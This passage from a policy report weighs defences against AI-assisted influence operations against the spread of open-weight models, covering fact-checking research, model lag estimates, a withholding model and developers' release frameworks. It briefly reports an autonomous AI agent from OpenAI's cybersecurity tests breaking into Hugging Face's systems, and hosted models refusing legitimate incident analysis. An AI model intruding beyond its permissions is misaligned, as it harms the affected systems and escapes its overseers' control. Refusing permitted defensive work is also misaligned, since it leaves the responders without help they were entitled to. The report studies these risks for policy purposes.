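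Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small increase in doubt can outweigh the benefit, because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. If every point of misplaced belief or doubt is equally bad, the American figures imply that the fact-check that emphasised the speaker does more good than harm only when at least about 23% of the claims someone reads are false, which is true of few people. However, some mistakes matter more than others. Believing a false election date can make someone miss the vote, while slightly doubting a true story may do no harm.

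Whether the side effect should count against fact-checking also depends on the outcome measured. Both kinds of fact-check improved Americans' overall ability to tell true claims from false ones, despite the added doubt, but the tips and the news coverage did not. In Poland, none of the interventions clearly improved that ability, and news coverage without context about the rarity of misinformation reduced it.

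Supporters of prebunking reply that it largely avoids the problem. The Instagram study cites a recent meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues in which prebunking improved the recognition of manipulation without making people unduly sceptical of credible content. This is reassuring about recognition in experiments, but it doesn't show how a permanent campaign would affect people who see its warnings every week.

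There is a good case for teaching people to recognise reliable news as well as false news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People were generally good at telling true news from false, but better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, which means many were already more sceptical than they needed to be.

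A gentler warning may not be enough to correct this. Hameleers and van der Meer told some of their 1,105 American participants that honest information is far more common than misinformation, and found no overall effect on how well people judged the truth (*Striking the balance between fake and real*). Hoes (2026) suggests replacing tips on spotting fakes with tips on finding trustworthy content. In an experiment she published with Sacha Altay and Andrea De Angelis in 2024, such tips improved people's judgement and their trust in traditional media. This approach needs reliable media to point to, so it would suit Denmark better than a country whose government controls the main broadcasters.

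### Conversations that correct false beliefs

AI can also argue against falsehoods. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant explained the theory and the evidence for it to GPT-4 Turbo, which replied to those arguments over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A printed fact-check can't respond to each reader's own reasons, which may explain why the effects of the conversations lasted much longer than those of the fact-checks that Hoes and colleagues tested.

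The main difficulty is getting believers to take part, since few people accepted even the paid political conversations that Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised. A corrective chatbot would probably attract mostly people who already have doubts. Most research on reducing conspiracy beliefs took place in Western countries, according to PsyPost's account of a review of 56 samples with 27,996 people.

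New claims are harder to correct than old ones. A model can draw on decades of evidence about the Moon landings, but there may be nothing reliable to cite within hours of a forged recording appearing. An operator can fill that gap with articles written by an open model, which chatbots may then find and repeat, as some did with the false claims about James Talarico. The operator can also use an open model to hold persuasive conversations, with no provider to stop them.

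### Elections that people can check

Election officials can reduce the damage from false claims of fraud by making the process easy to verify. Paper ballots allow a recount, observers from rival parties can watch the counting, and officials can publish results for each polling station so that anyone can add them up. If a campaign then claims that someone changed the totals, its opponents can point to this evidence.

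Such procedures help most if voters know about them before an accusation appears. John Carey and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* in 2025 that, in the United States and Brazil, advance explanations of election safeguards and corrections from credible sources both increased confidence in elections. Their experiments measured beliefs, so they can't show whether better explanations would have prevented a riot after a disputed election.

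The messenger probably matters as well, because voters who distrust the election authority may also distrust its account of its own safeguards. Two of the three experiments in Sherlock, Hopkins and Moore's *Who are Effective and Trustworthy Messengers for Election-Related Communications?* were designed to compare messengers. One practical approach would be for officials from rival parties to give the explanation together.

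Impartial investigations take time, and an operator with an open model could slow them down by sending election offices thousands of different complaints and requests for records. Officials may be legally required to answer even the suspicious ones, whereas a platform can delete posts it suspects. Offices that expect this need a quick way to group similar requests, and they could use a model of their own to do it.

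### What open models give defenders

Open weights let a newsroom run a model on its own computers, which could matter a great deal when it has received a leaked document that it can't risk uploading. A Kenyan fact-checking group could train an open model to find repeated claims in Swahili.

The clearest evidence that open models help comes from research on the defences. Wang and colleagues measured emotion in tweets with a version of RoBERTa, a language model whose weights Facebook published in 2019, and Roozenbeek and colleagues did the same in their study of X. These studies show that researchers use open weights. They don't show that defenders would gain much from the release of a new leading model, because RoBERTa is very small by current standards.

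There is even less evidence about newsrooms and election offices. A useful trial would give some of them an open model, others a hosted model and a third group no new tool. Researchers could plant harmless test material and compare how quickly and accurately each group found it. If the hosted model worked as well as the open one, the benefits of publishing weights would be limited to privacy, independence and perhaps lower cost.

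Defenders also have to meet a higher standard than attackers. CopyCop could keep operating after publishing articles that contained a model's stray notes, but an election office that wrongly called a genuine recording fake would damage its credibility. Defenders therefore need people to check the model's output, and those people may be scarcer than computing power.

### Comparing the defences

No single measure comes close to stopping an influence operation, so their combined effect matters more. ScienceUpFirst's *Tackling Misinformation Requires Combatting it From All Angles* (2022) summarises a study which concluded that measures are unlikely to work in isolation but can substantially reduce misinformation when combined. For example, if three defences each removed 20% of the harm that got past the previous one, together they would remove about 49%. The total would be smaller if all three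 mainly protected the same well-informed people.

The effects in the table use different measures, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean a better defence.

| Defence | Best available measure of its effect | Duration | Reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and removal | No controlled estimate | Until operators replace the accounts | Everyone on the platform | Passing a phone check costs operators $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan |
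| Provenance marks and detection | No trial of the effect on belief | As long as the mark survives | People and newsrooms that check | Equipment, software and staff |
| Prebunking videos | About 5% better recognition on YouTube; effect on sharing unclear | Probably weeks; longer with reminders | About 967,000 viewers in one campaign | About $0.05 per view |
| Classroom teaching | Significantly better judgement of true and false information | At least four months | 13,500 students in the Bihar trial, with some benefit to parents | Four months of lessons |
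| Fact-checks | False claims rated 0.35 points lower in the US, true ones 0.11 lower | Less than a week after one exposure | People who see the correction | Professional staff |
| Community Notes | Further spread cut by more than half | While the note is visible | Fewer than 10% of notes appear | Mostly volunteers' time |
| Conversations with AI | Belief in a conspiracy theory reduced by about 20% | At least two months | People willing to talk | Computing, plus the cost of finding participants |
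| Explaining election safeguards | Greater confidence in elections | Uncertain | Voters who hear and trust the messenger | Public information campaigns and staff |

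## Whether defences can improve as fast as capable models spread

A better account check or a new school course protects people only once it is in place. When a capability appears in hosted models some months before it reaches open-weight models, platforms and governments can use those months to prepare. They can introduce some defences in that time, but others take years, and governments and companies have also dismantled several that they already had.

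### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Training the best model costs more every year, but once a model reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls rapidly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts this delay at a year or less in *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings.

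Watching the few companies that can afford to train a leading model is easier than keeping everyone else from a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Toner asks readers to imagine a nuclear bomb that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch the large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects that a permanent effort to stop capable models from spreading would become just as intrusive and would still fail. But she criticises supporters of open models who end the argument there, because the danger of attacks would remain.

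She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability for a limited time, as they do now when they keep their leading models private. Researchers can also forecast the capability earlier, so that preparation begins before any model has it. For influence operations, one such forecast is the warning by Schroeder and colleagues about swarms of AI agents. It gives platforms something specific to prepare for, even if the swarms prove less effective than the researchers fear.

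Toner doesn't promise that the strategy will work. If AI advances very quickly, societies may face several new kinds of misuse at once, along with economic disruption and international crises, and she is pessimistic about how they would cope. The buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make. Someone may also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation more capable. Something similar happened with persuasion when Hackenburg and colleagues added a reward model to Llama 3.1, making it more persuasive after Meta had already published the weights. There is no buffer against this kind of improvement, although the data for this one was hard to collect.

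Toner's examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons, which involve fairly distinct capabilities. An influence operation draws on many capabilities, each with its own buffer. The buffer for writing passable propaganda in a major language ended years ago. A small Llama 3 model is apparently good enough for CopyCop. A buffer remains only for capabilities that open models still lack, which may include running believable accounts for months without supervision.

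### How far open models trail hosted ones

Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

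The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It has grown daily since and will shrink when someone publishes a better open model. Earlier releases show no steady trend. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B arrived 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and of four months for January to May 2026.

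The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157 and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, though some of the scores come from only a few tests. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, much as Toner does.

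The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on material that resembles a public test, so private benchmarks may be a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar work.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
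|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best open model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

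None of these estimates measures how well a model persuades voters or runs fake accounts, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. The lag in persuasion could be shorter than three months, because size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among the tuned models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The lag in running a whole operation could be longer. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, the open models struggled even when the tasks were well defined. Running an operation involves some similar office work, such as planning a campaign, keeping track of accounts and reporting the results.

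An operator may also get a capability well before or after a model's weights are released. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A military intelligence agency can buy or rent that much hardware, but a small group of activists might have to wait for a smaller model. The Russians behind Dark Clark used ChatGPT instead of waiting, and accepted the risk of exposure.

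### How long defences take to build

Platforms can act fastest, sometimes removing a network's accounts within days, as with the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. A government or platform that already has a prebunking video can show it to a million people within weeks. Improving a complicated system takes longer. X took about three years to cut the average wait for a published Community Note to two weeks.

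Laws usually take years to come into effect. The European Commission proposed new rules on political advertising in November 2021, including a duty to label adverts and disclose who paid for them. Most of the rules began to apply in October 2025, almost four years later. If open models trail the leading hosted models by three or four months, they could have caught up about a dozen times in that period.

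Building resilience through schools takes even longer. In 2014, Finland approved a national curriculum that made "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret and produce many kinds of text and media, a goal in every subject. Schools began using it in August 2016. The children who started school that month will be the first voters educated entirely under it. They turn 18 in 2027, 13 years after its approval. Finland had taught media literacy long before this curriculum, so its full effort goes back further.

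The EU's Democracy Shield shows how long it can take to set up a new institution. The Commission presented this package of measures against foreign interference and disinformation in November 2025, with a European Centre for Democratic Resilience as one of its main parts. In April 2026, TEPSA's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience* described the centre as recently established.

By October the Centre's joint projects included crisis exercises, shared methods for detecting foreign manipulation, and work on how to measure democratic resilience, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up democratic resilience drive, extending it to candidate nations* (2026). Member states invited seven neighbouring countries and Kosovo to take part. This is a real gain because the invitation includes Albania, North Macedonia and Kosovo, which score lowest in the Media Literacy Index.

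Other parts of the Centre do not exist yet. The European Commission's *The Centre opens a call for independent stakeholders* (2026) invites organisations to apply by 17 January 2027 to join a platform for working with the Centre. Fact-checkers, researchers and media literacy groups are among those eligible. The platform should start work in spring 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new push against disinformation through democratic resilience platform* (2026). If open models lag hosted ones by four months, a capability that first appeared in a hosted model when the Commission presented the Shield would have reached open models about a year before the platform's planned start.

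The Centre's powers and funding are also still disputed. The European Parliament's *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield* (2026) reports that members want binding tools, stronger sanctions, and a legal mandate and dedicated budget for the Centre. Alliance4Europe's *AgoraEU 2028-2034* (2026), a statement by a campaign group, complains about the gap between the €10.72 billion Parliament wants for a related funding programme and the €6 billion offered by the national governments in the Council. That programme also pays for culture and media, so only part of either sum would strengthen defences against influence operations.

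### How quickly defences can disappear

The US government ended much of its work against foreign influence in a few months. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 because Congress had not extended its mandate, as KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation* reports. A smaller office, R/FIMI, replaced it.

According to ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals, President Trump ordered a review of the State Department's R/FIMI office in January 2025, the department dismissed about 80 contractors and ended nearly all the related contracts in March, and it put the remaining 40 or so employees on paid leave on 16 April. The attorney general had already disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. No comparable State Department office had replaced R/FIMI when Lawfare discussed the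 closure in 2026.

*Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation*, published by The Independent, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the office of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans. Supporters could point to a major disinformation campaign it exposed in Africa and an agreement on countering disinformation it negotiated with about two dozen countries. Nobody appears to have measured whether its closure made anyone easier to deceive. Because the office dealt with foreign information, the loss may be greater for African newsrooms than for American voters. Companies such as Recorded Future and OpenAI still expose influence operations, but they choose their own targets and have no duty to warn a foreign government.

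Platforms can also withdraw defences quickly. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. It is unclear how much protection this removed, since neither method reaches most misleading posts. Meta could bring the fact-checkers back in a few months, whereas a government that has lost a team of analysts may need years to train another.

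Both reversals followed complaints about censorship. If one party believes that a defence is directed against it, the defence may last only until that party wins an election. In Europe, TEPSA warns that illiberal politicians could instead take over the Democracy Shield and use it for their own purposes. Measures that all parties have reason to want, such as paper ballots and observers from rival parties at the count, may survive a change of government better than an office that judges what is disinformation.

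### Whom withholding delays

If defenders need more time than the lag gives them, a developer could wait longer before publishing, but this delays only people who can't get an equivalent model elsewhere. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models this mathematically with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, look for a substitute while the developer withholds the weights. So do defenders, who are scattered across many organisations. Opportunistic users don't, but they would misuse the model if it became easy to get.

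An agency might get a substitute by stealing weights, buying access through a middleman or waiting for a foreign developer to publish. Commey combines these routes into a substitution rate, λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a group with a rate of 4 finds a substitute after three months on average. Rates for independent routes add up, so an agency with three routes that would each take a year on average has a total rate of 3 and an average wait of four months. Commey also assumes that the chance of success in the coming week stays the same however long the search has lasted.

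In his illustrative baseline, adversaries get around the restriction on a model at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. Withholding the model then gives adversaries an advantage because they tend to get access first, as they do whenever their rate is higher than the defenders'.

The rates also determine who gains from a release. If a model is withheld for t years, the probability that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt), and only in that case would a release have given the group something new. At the baseline rates, this probability after one year is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so a release would add more to the defenders' abilities if the model were equally useful to both. Opportunistic users would gain the most, because hardly any of them would have found a substitute.

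The result reverses if defenders are quicker. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, the figures are 82% and 22% respectively. Even when adversaries have a high rate, so that most of them would soon have had a substitute, they may gain more than defenders from a model's release if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Withholding capable models from open release can hamper defenders, as an incident in July 2026 shows. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its own internal cybersecurity tests. Commey recounts that Hugging Face's response team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model it ran on its own machines.

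The argument that restriction mainly hurts defenders is less convincing for influence operations than for cybersecurity, because defenders against influence operations probably need open models less often. A newsroom or an election office can usually subscribe to a hosted model, which is unlikely to refuse a request to compare 500 suspicious posts. Either may still need an open model for a confidential document, or for extremist material that a hosted model would refuse to process.

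The part of the argument about adversaries applies more directly. CopyCop already has a model that does what it needs, so withholding an equivalent one would not slow it down. Commey argues that restriction in such a case is justified only if the other misuse and lasting damage it prevents outweigh what defenders lose. For influence operations, that other misuse would mainly be by small domestic groups.

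### The race between a defence and a substitute

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights after a waiting period. The head start is useful only if the defenders put a protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy the protection, λ is the adversaries' substitution rate, and τ is the waiting period in years. A defence that takes two years on average to deploy has a μ of 0.5, and one that takes a month has a μ of 12. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if there were no deadline. The second part is the chance that either side finishes within the waiting period.

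If adversaries need three months on average, λ is 4 per year. For a two-year defence and a one-year waiting period, the first part of the formula is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 0.989. Multiplying them gives a 0.11 chance of success. For a one-month defence and a three-month waiting period, the two parts are 0.75 and 0.982, and the chance of success is 0.74. The table applies the formula to other defences.

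| Average time to deploy | Possible example | Three-month wait | One-year wait | Unlimited wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Removing a known network of accounts | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1 month | Showing a finished prebunking video | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 months | Teaching a short school course | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1 year | Setting up a new office | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 years | Passing a simple law | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
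| 11 years | Educating a generation of voters | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The examples are rough guesses, but the pattern does not depend on them. Waiting longer barely helps a slow defence, because adversaries usually find a substitute long before the waiting period ends. Even if adversaries needed six months on average instead of three, the two-year defence would still have only a 0.18 probability of succeeding with a one-year wait. Commey therefore recommends tying the public release to what defenders have completed instead of to a date. For influence operations, a suitable milestone might be platforms catching most of the harmless test accounts that auditors create with the new model.

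Using 4 for λ treats the lag between open and hosted models as if it were the time adversaries need to find a substitute. Commey stresses that these are different quantities, and nobody has measured the second. The results also depend on his assumption that adversaries' chance of success stays constant over time. If a substitute always arrived after exactly three months, a one-month defence would be ready in time with a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.74, while a two-year defence would rise only to 0.12. Even 0.12 is too high for a law, since hardly any parliament could draft, pass and enforce one in three months.

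The formula counts a defence that arrives a day late as a complete failure. This may be reasonable for a vaccine against an engineered virus, but influence operations continue for years, and a late defence still protects people afterwards. How long a society is exposed is therefore more informative. Commey doesn't calculate this, but it follows from his assumptions. If the developer never published the weights and λ were 4, adversaries would have the capability for an average of about 21 months before a defence that takes two years to develop was ready, and about eight days if the defence took one month.

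Doubling the adversaries' average search time to six months would cut the 21 months only to about 19. Halving the time needed for the defence, from two years to one, would cut them to about 10. When defences are slow, a society gains much more by speeding them up than by delaying the model a few more months.

### How the model ranks release policies

Commey then compares four policies by their welfare, meaning their benefits minus their harms, which has no natural unit. Besides the rates, he has to assume how much people gain from access, how much harm opportunistic misuse does, how well built-in safeguards deter it, and how much permanent damage a release may do. He also runs 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and repeats this with narrower and wider ranges for each input.

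| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Ranks first, main ranges | Ranks first, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Hosted or otherwise controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

In the baseline case, giving selected defenders the model 1.72 years before others wins by a small margin. Commey warns against treating that period as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. Across the main ranges, immediate release with safeguards wins most often. The percentage of combinations in which a policy wins depends on which combinations were chosen, so it is not the probability that the policy is right.

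Controlled access ranks first in 7.7% of combinations with the narrow ranges and in 32.3% with the wide ones, where it almost equals release with safeguards. The harm from opportunistic misuse has a particularly strong influence. Controlled access ranks first in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes matters less, with the share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. People who agree about the lag will therefore tend to favour release if they expect large benefits from open models, and control if they expect a lot of casual misuse.

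For influence operations, the ranking probably makes safeguarded release look better than it is. The main ranges assume that safeguards deter between 30% and 85% of opportunistic misuse. Refusals deter much less propaganda than that, and versions without safeguards are easy to download. If safeguards deter almost nobody, safeguarded release has little advantage over release with minimal restrictions, which ranks last at the baseline.

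Defenders also need time to put published weights to use. In a separate test, Commey included this delay for both sides. Immediate release with safeguards beat the defenders-first policy only when defenders were quicker to use the weights than sophisticated adversaries. CopyCop could publish rewritten articles, mistakes included, as soon as its servers were running, but an election office would first have to choose a model, test it and train its staff.

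### Harm that builds up slowly

Loss of trust in elections or in genuine evidence builds up over years and across several model releases. Because it does not arrive at a recognisable moment, the idea of a race between defences and the spread of models does not suit it well.

Commey's model represents lasting damage only crudely. The continuing harm at any time depends on who has access then, not on what happened before, so it falls as soon as defenders catch up. But voters who have heard false accusations of fraud for five years will not regain their trust on the day a platform installs a better detector. Commey does include a one-time loss for lasting damage, but for an immediate release he sets it in advance, so it is the same whether society then remains exposed for a month or for ten years.

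He also discounts the future at 35% a year, so harm five years from now counts for about 17% as much as the same harm today, and harm ten years from now for about 3%. Such a high rate may suit decisions about software flaws, which people can repair within months, but it nearly removes the gradual decline of institutions from the calculation. Commey kept the discount rate fixed in all his combinations of inputs, so his results do not show which policy would rank first if slow harms counted for more.

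In the model, defences last forever once deployed. In practice, the effect of a prebunking video fades within weeks or months, and a new government can close an office that counters foreign influence. If such an office lasted four years on average before a government closed it, and the next government took two years to rebuild it, the country would have it only two-thirds of the time, however early it was first set up.

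When harm is slow, slow defences are also worth more than the formula suggests. Finland's curriculum needs more than a decade to reach a generation of voters, so the next open model would almost always arrive first. But if trust declines over twenty years, a defence that takes eleven years to build can still protect people for the remaining nine, provided that governments maintain it and the lessons remain useful as models change.

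## How release decisions take resilience into account

Most rules for releasing AI models set a fixed limit on a model's capabilities, regardless of how well a society can defend itself. In November 2026 the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai published a framework in which the limit also depends on society's resilience. Other companies and governments treat political manipulation in very different ways, and some hardly consider it before a release.

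### A threshold that moves with resilience

Tse and colleagues, who wrote the framework, assess a release on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the reviewer considers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where, by whom and under what rules people use the model | People can use it in any setting, without the developer's oversight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of user gets the model at once, and some can modify it |
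| Enabling capability | What the model can do without added safeguards | Reviewers have to consider what a skilled team could get out of it by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders can adapt the model too |

The model crosses the threshold when the risk from the other three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb. A model might therefore be acceptable in a country that has just trained its election officials to check recordings, but not five years later if the government has ended the training.

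The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions without safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by hosting the model or giving vetted researchers access first. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it, so hosting sites and others have to limit the damage.

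The new framework adds resilience to the three dimensions used in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory placed most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively. If today's models got the same result, the new framework would allow their full publication only where society could absorb the effect. Tse and colleagues don't work through such a case.

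The framework also provides no scale for resilience and no rule for combining the four dimensions, and recommends a "holistic judgment" instead. Suppose two reviewers agree about everything a model can do. One is impressed by a country's fact-checkers and chooses the green zone, while the other worries that platforms there are slow to remove fake accounts and chooses yellow. Both have followed the framework, so a developer that wants to release the model could listen to the more optimistic reviewer.

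A single rating for all threats would make this worse, because Tse and colleagues' examples of resilience range from lessons in spotting misinformation to checks on DNA orders.

Existing indices measure resilience so poorly that a precise-looking scale might be worse than none. But the framework could have required reviewers to write down which defences they are relying on and how they know these work. It lists changes that should lead a developer to repeat its tests, such as new training data or a different form of release. All of these changes concern the model, so the closure of a country's main fact-checking organisation would not trigger a new assessment.

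Tse and colleagues also exclude what they call systemic risks, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these worse. They don't say whether a gradual loss of trust in elections is such a risk. If it is, the framework leaves out one of the main ways influence operations could do lasting harm.

### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai had staged a release of its own in August 2026, three months before the framework appeared. The model, GLM-5.3, was much better at attacking software than its predecessor. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, up from 24.4%. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended.

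Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced it would hold back its new model's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. Other customers could already use a hosted version, but Z.ai limited the most sensitive attack features to vetted partners. It published the weights after finishing its evaluations.

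According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. OpenAI and Anthropic go further and permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably make cyberattacks worse much faster. Tests of another open model, Kimi K3, were less alarming. In July, British and American government institutes found that it did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

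Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to illustrate how a developer can choose between forms of release. The case shows that a company committed to open weights will accept a delay, but it offers little evidence about resilience to influence operations, because Z.ai was acting on cyber risks. Z.ai also announced how long the delay would last, but no condition for how well prepared anyone had to be when it ended.

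Two weeks can make a difference in cybersecurity, where a programmer may be able to fix a known flaw in a day. Z.ai listed 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects when it announced the model. Defences against influence operations usually take longer. By Commey's formula, if adversaries need three months on average to find a substitute, a defence that takes a month to deploy has only about a 34% chance of being ready within two weeks.

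### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on manipulation

OpenAI used to assess how persuasive its models were before it released them. It stopped in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two reasons: many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and persuasion does not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company may now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue.

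One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability leaves room for resilience. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, so a society's ability to repair damage could be a reason not to track the capability. But the capability must also meet the definition of severe harm, and a foreign campaign could decide an election without meeting it, because the campaign need not kill anyone or destroy any property. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have no reason to resume its assessments even if a country lost all its fact-checkers and election observers.

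Usage rules and investigations can work for a hosted model, as with Dark Clark, but not for published weights. The Preparedness Framework treats publishing weights as a reason for a new assessment, but only of the capabilities it tracks. In August 2025, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned an open-weight model for biological and cyber misuse to estimate the worst that people could do with it.

Manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to comply with European and Californian law. The framework explicitly covers influence operations and election interference. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and sorts models into risk tiers. It does neither for manipulation, and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release addresses manipulation better than testing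 the model beforehand. That is reasonable for ChatGPT, but it would leave a reviewer of open weights with almost no evidence to assess.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan). A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, making severe, large-scale harm more likely. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still describes the threshold as exploratory.

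For each threshold, the company recommends how well a developer should protect the weights from theft. For manipulation, it argues against very costly protection, partly because the harm would develop slowly and partly because society can defend itself. It therefore treats resilience as a reason for weaker controls, but it cites no measurement of these defences. It also recommends the same level of protection for models that could help to build biological weapons, where it says that defences are difficult to build. The difference in resilience therefore does not change the recommended level.

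Google DeepMind (2026) also describes a way to test manipulation on people. Participants are randomly assigned to a group without AI or to one of two AI groups, and researchers check how their attitudes and behaviour change. This could show whether a model has reached the threshold, but not how quickly a platform would remove a network of accounts run by that model.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both written down how a rival's release could affect their own decisions. Google DeepMind accepts that its model adds less risk if a similar one with weak safeguards is already public. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in such a case, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Neither company has a comparable rule for when society's defences get better or worse. Google DeepMind's framework also allows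 open release of a model that has reached a threshold if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Government rules and a tiered proposal

The EU has a voluntary code that helps developers comply with its AI Act. According to Georgetown University's CSET, developers who follow the code must always assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

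Under the code, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to justify them to the EU's AI Office. They also have to collect information from outside the model, such as records of past incidents and forecasts. They could include evidence about platforms and election authorities, but these steps don't require it. Whether a change in resilience would affect a release therefore depends on the developer. The code's stated aim is to protect people and democracy within the EU, so a developer could follow it conscientiously without considering elections elsewhere, such as in Kenya.

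The United States once planned to monitor the risks of open models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence on their marginal risk and prepare to act if that risk became too high. Such monitoring might have shown whether weaker defences made influence operations more damaging, though too late for models already in circulation.

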